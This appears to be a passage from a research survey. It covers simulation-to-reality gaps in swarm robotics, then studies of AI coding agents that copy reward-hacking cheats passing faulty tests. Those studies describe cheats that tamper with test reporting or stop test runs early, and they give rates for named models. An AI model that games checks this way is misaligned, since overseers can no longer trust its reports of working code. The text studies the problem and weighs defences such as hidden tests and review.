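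*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) tests how well a pseudo-reality predicts real performance. It uses 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all with results from real e-pucks. It tests two kinds of pseudo-reality: a fixed model chosen by hand, and a new random model for each controller. Error is the squared difference between predicted and real performance, relative to real performance.

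| Measure | Design simulator | Fixed pseudo-reality | Random pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Median error, evolved networks | Almost 26 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Median error, modular controllers | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Pairs ranked correctly, all | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, same type of controller | 45% | 46% | 45% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, different types | 51% | 67% | 60% |

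An error of 26 corresponds to a prediction about six times the real result. Testing in a pseudo-reality is a much better way to predict that an evolved network will perform worse than expected, and it can often show whether an evolved or a modular controller will do better. It is no better than chance for choosing between two controllers of the same type. Using the median result from 30 random models instead of one raised the overall share of correctly ranked pairs only to about 53%.

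Ligot and Birattari also tried designing controllers in the fixed pseudo-reality, but this did not improve performance on real robots. Evolved networks designed there lost an average of 86% of their simulated performance, compared with 81% for those designed in the usual simulator. For Chocolate, the losses were 25% and 29%. The pseudo-reality was useful for testing controllers because they had not been optimised against it.

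### What early stopping requires

Ending the search sooner could limit overdesign, but the simulator's scores keep rising, so the designer needs a separate measurement to decide when to stop. Trials on real robots are the most reliable, but the 2016 experiment used 120 of them to compare four stopping points for one task.

Ligot and Birattari suggest using a pseudo-reality instead, since a growing difference between its scores and the design simulator's would be a sign of overdesign. But choosing a stopping point means comparing earlier and later versions of the same type of controller, and in their data pseudo-realities ranked controllers of the same type no better than chance. Versions from different stages of one run might be easier to tell apart, but this would need testing. If designers repeatedly chose controllers by their pseudo-reality scores, those scores would also become a target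 and lose some of their value as a test.

Hasselmann and colleagues consider early stopping promising but say it needs more research before it is reliable. Restricting the controller to modules has stronger support, because researchers have compared it with evolved networks on real robots across several missions.

### Scores that lead to a dead end

Early stopping doesn't help if the score leads the search to a dead end from the start. Suppose robots have to enter a shelter with walls on three sides, and evolution uses a score, called the fitness function, that rewards them for being close to the shelter's centre. Robots behind the back wall can score well by pressing against it. To reach the entrance they first have to move away from the centre, which lowers their score, so evolution discards controllers that begin to do this.

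Novelty search rewards controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones, whatever their score. Once many controllers have left their robots behind the wall, another that does the same gets little reward, while one that sends robots around the side gets more because its behaviour is new. The designer still has to decide which aspects of behaviour to compare, such as where the robots finish.

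According to Francesca and Birattari, Gomes and others introduced novelty search to swarm robotics in 2013. They evolved controllers for aggregation and resource sharing, and compared novelty search with ordinary evolution and a mixture of the two. Francesca and Birattari report that novelty search in general resists settling too early on one solution. The experiments were only in simulation, so they do not show whether the behaviours would work on real robots. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms based on repertoires of behaviors* (Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari, 2023) combines novelty search with modular design.

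### Current work on swarm controllers

In a doctoral thesis, Ligot (2023) wrote that nobody could yet say which automatic design method would perform best on physical robots. Researchers lacked a suitable way to compare methods and a reliable way to predict real performance.

New methods still often rely on simulation. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) trained simulated robots to explore indoor spaces using only a camera. In a detailed physics simulator, its best controller visited 36% more regions than one produced with CMA-ES, an advanced evolutionary algorithm. The paper cites the 2021 comparison as evidence that CMA-ES is effective, although in that study CMA-ES controllers barely outperformed a random walk on real robots.

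Behaviour trained in simulation can transfer to real robots. Díez and Aznar mention a 2021 project in which drone swarms trained in simulation flew in formation in the real world. But the 2021 comparison found differences between algorithms in simulation that vanished on real robots, so the 36% advantage needs to be tested on real robots too.

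## How AI agents copy work that passes a faulty check

A simulator's errors mislead the search that uses it. In a team of AI agents, an automatic check's errors can also mislead agents that start later, because they can see which earlier work passed. Many such teams keep a shared record of each agent's work and whether the check accepted or rejected it, and later agents read this record before writing their own. All accepted work gets the same mark, whether or not it serves the true objective, G.

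Like a constant reward per visit, this mark favours whatever earns it most often. Suppose a team can honestly solve 5 of 20 programming tasks, but a trick passes the check on all 20. If one agent tries every task honestly and another uses the trick on every task, the record will contain 25 accepted programs, 20 of them fake. An agent that looks there for an example of successful work will probably find a fake one.

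### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy work that passes a faulty check. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (2025). Each problem has one visible test that expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

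This case is extreme because the check rejected correct programs and accepted cheats. Most real checks are better, but faults are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five agent benchmarks and found that leading models, given only the task description, could pass the check by cheating in 323 of them (16%).

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team agents with an empty record did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

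When Vaid added a single accepted cheat to the record, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. The same addition raised cheating by gpt-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Permission or a ready-made method

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take the accepted mark as permission, because it suggests that the team tolerates cheating. Or they may copy the cheat because the record gives them working code for a test that no correct program can pass. To distinguish between the two, Vaid kept the cheat in the record and changed the signs of approval around it.

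| What the record showed | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Accepted cheat, with the sentence on how acceptance works | 81 of 84 (96%) |
| The same, without labels | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The same, without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Cheat with neither labels nor the sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 59 of 172 (34%) |

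The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The audit result is the clearest evidence for permission. The code was the same as in an ordinary accepted record, but one added line cut cheating from 96% to 68%. The experiment with lone agents points the same way, because the sentence about acceptance raised cheating without showing any code. (It may also have changed what the agents took their goal to be.)

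Agents also copied cheats that hadn't been approved. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, an anonymous snippet of working code raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 to 12 of 60, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on a teammate's example.

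A cheat also has to look usable for agents to copy it. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record. These agents had no example to follow and no sign of approval, so the apparent impossibility of passing honestly may itself encourage cheating.

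Vaid also looked for a representation of permission in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A probe, a simple detector trained on that activity, scored 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed. An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this result adds little to the label experiments.

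A study outside programming gives better evidence that permission can lead agents to break rules even when nobody shows them how. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models chose a supplier under a regulation that required certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Choosing an uncertified supplier takes no special technique, but a manager's demands and reports of how other agents had fared each led to many violations. Even a penalty could act as permission, since Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the prompt mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit.

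Both explanations therefore have support, and they call for different remedies. Correcting the label removes the permission to cheat, but a rejected cheat can still do harm as long as other agents can read the method.

### Networks, warnings and limits

Vaid also tested whether one cheat could spread through a large group without any labels. Each of 12 networks had 256 agents, and each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after the same number of rounds.

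Warnings worked best before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked accepted. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated with it and 81 without it). Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before any work is marked accepted.

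How long the effect lasts is less clear. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. This may be because the networks had no acceptance labels, but the experiments did not test that explanation.

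The results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test each. The rates may not apply where honest work can pass, because it then competes with cheats for space in the record.

### From trained agents to clean ones

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied tasks that can be solved honestly. They gave small open models documents about weaknesses in testing software, then trained them by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests. Two of the resulting agents served as sources of cheats. The one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly interfered with how the testing software reported results, while the one based on Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test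 run early.

Clean agents built on 14 models then saw 3, 5 or 10 of a source's accepted programs, all written for other tasks, before attempting 163 hard problems. In a second set-up, they could consult a shared memory of past submissions and test results. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the normal check and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often some of the clean agents cheated with the Qwen-based source.

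| Clean agent | After 3 programs | After 10 programs | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The source's tricks spread to much stronger models. The Gemma-based source had less influence, probably because its bare command to stop looked unrelated to the task, while the other source's extra file looked like ordinary testing code. Sources that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning caused cheating in at most about 2% of cases.

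A model that rarely cheats on its first attempt may cheat more often when it can revise its work. When GPT-5.5's first program failed and it could revise its code using the error messages, it cheated at least once in 14.5% of cases after seeing three programs from the Qwen-based source, and in 24.9% after seeing ten. The two studies also give no basis for ranking companies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, while most OpenAI models readily did, but in this study the older Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most susceptible models and GPT-5.5 among the least.

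An agent that cheats can also get more work. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model assign each task to one of four agents, based on the agents' past submissions and pass rates. Several coordinators chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, even though these coordinators did not cheat.

### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for cheating to grow along a chain of agents, each of which sees k accepted programs from the one before. Suppose a small fraction x of those programs are cheats. An agent then has a chance of about k·x of seeing one. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing one, and u the probability that it passes the check without cheating when it has seen none. In each attempt, it produces an accepted cheat with probability k·x·θ and other accepted work with probability close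 to u. The fraction of cheats in the next agent's examples is therefore about R·x, where

R = k·θ/u.

Cheating grows from a low level if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 for an agent that honestly passes 80% of the time, so a 2% share of cheats falls to about 1.3%. If the tasks are harder and the agent honestly passes only 20% of the time, R is 2.5 and the same 2% share rises to 5%. The agent is no more willing to cheat on the harder tasks, but fewer honest solutions pass, so cheats make up a larger share of the work that does.

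The experiments broadly fit this account. On hard tasks, cheating among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents grew along the chain after the original source had left, while on the full set of tasks it declined. The researchers also added genuine solutions to the hard-task chains, and had predicted that cheating would decline once these made up about 53% of the candidate programs. Cheating declined at that level and at 69%, but persisted at 36%.

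For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimate of R was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when cheats came with code comments justifying them, and below 1 when they came without them. These justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, though nobody asked for this. Agents may be more likely to copy cheats with convincing comments, which would favour such comments just as imitation favours options with high payoffs.

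### What review costs

Code review can lower R if it keeps cheats from reaching the next agent. If a reviewer accepts a fraction a of cheats and a fraction b of honest work that passes the check, R is multiplied by a/b. If R is 2.5, a reviewer that accepts 10% of cheats and 80% of honest work reduces it to 0.31. A reviewer that accepts 5% of cheats but only 10% of honest work reduces it to 1.25, so cheating still grows. Rejecting honest work wastes effort and removes examples that dilute the cheats.

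Hu and colleagues tested code review in teams of AI agents where a cheating planner advised clean coders. Asking coders to review their own work reduced cheating for every model tested, but most models still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers stopped most cheats, and several let almost none through, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the tests, so a faulty check can also mislead the reviewer meant to catch its errors.

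The formula assumes that rejected work disappears. In Vaid's reviewer experiment, it stayed in the record, and about a third of agents still followed its example. Removing rejected cheats might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid leaves that test to future research.

### A fault in the shared evaluator

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, proposes treating the evaluator as part of the system and looking for the fault there, rather than blaming the agents for cheating. Akhbari distinguishes e, the score the system can compute, from q, the true quality of the work, and classifies exploits by the weakness in e that allows them. For example, if agents run an experiment with many random seeds and share only the best result, the fault is that the evaluator accepts a score from a single run.

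Akhbari uses the term "overfitting tax" for the loss caused by selecting with a faulty score, as when picking the best of N noisy finds. Designers should therefore strengthen the evaluator before attributing a higher score to better agents. They can also improve the evaluator while keeping the agents the same, and check whether an apparent gain remains.

A practical advantage of this approach is that repairing a shared check helps every agent that relies on it. Zhong and colleagues automate these repairs by having one AI model repeatedly look for ways to fool a check while another fixes them. But no finite set of checks is likely to cover everything. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that coverage falls towards zero as agents gain tools, because the number of things that can go wrong grows much faster than the number of checks. If each pair of tools needed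 its own check but designers wrote only one check per tool, 10 tools would have 22% coverage and 100 tools about 2%. The argument depends on this assumption about growth, and agents won't necessarily exploit the gaps in coverage.

In Vaid's results, cheating also depended on the model. With the same faulty test and an accepted cheat in view, gpt-5.6-luna almost always cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* that the fault lies mainly in the agents, which pursue generic goals because they cannot infer what their particular role requires. Their remedy is feedback drawn from the team's past actions. With feedback from a small trained model, a team using Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 27% to 47%. When the team's own model provided the feedback, the score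 fell to 17%. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether such feedback would reduce cheating.

When the fault is easy to find, it is better to start by fixing the check. The agents' own behaviour matters most when the check is hard to improve or the record already contains cheats.

### How this differs from imitation in a swarm

This copying resembles the weighted voter model, in which robots adopt a neighbour's choice without seeing how good it is. Language models can respond more strongly to a majority than those robots do, however. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed one agent in a group the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first position closely followed

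½ · (1 + tanh(β(m + h))),

where m is the share of agents holding the first position minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias towards the first position.

With β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.1, agents choose the first position 60% of the time when the group is evenly divided. But if 95% of the group holds the second position, an agent chooses the first only 4% of the time, so the group can stay on the second even though its members favour the first when evenly divided. At this β, a bias above about 0.27 would move the group to the first position. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups can get stuck this way on 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. In one experiment, 35 agents with a fixed opinion moved a group of 50 to the opposite side, and the group stayed there after the 35 left.

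Only the text given to each agent changes. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so the agents aren't learning in the usual sense. A fresh agent with a clean record should therefore show the model's usual behaviour, as it largely did when Vaid passed on only notes. But replacing the agents achieves little if the new ones read the same record.

The analogy also fails because language models respond to reasons as well as scores. Units that imitate success would not copy rejected work with a payoff of zero, but agents did copy rejected cheats, and comments justifying a cheat helped it spread. When Vaid added a note to the record acknowledging that the test was faulty, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that passed the test by cheating fell from 86% to 44%, although the cheat was still there and still marked accepted.
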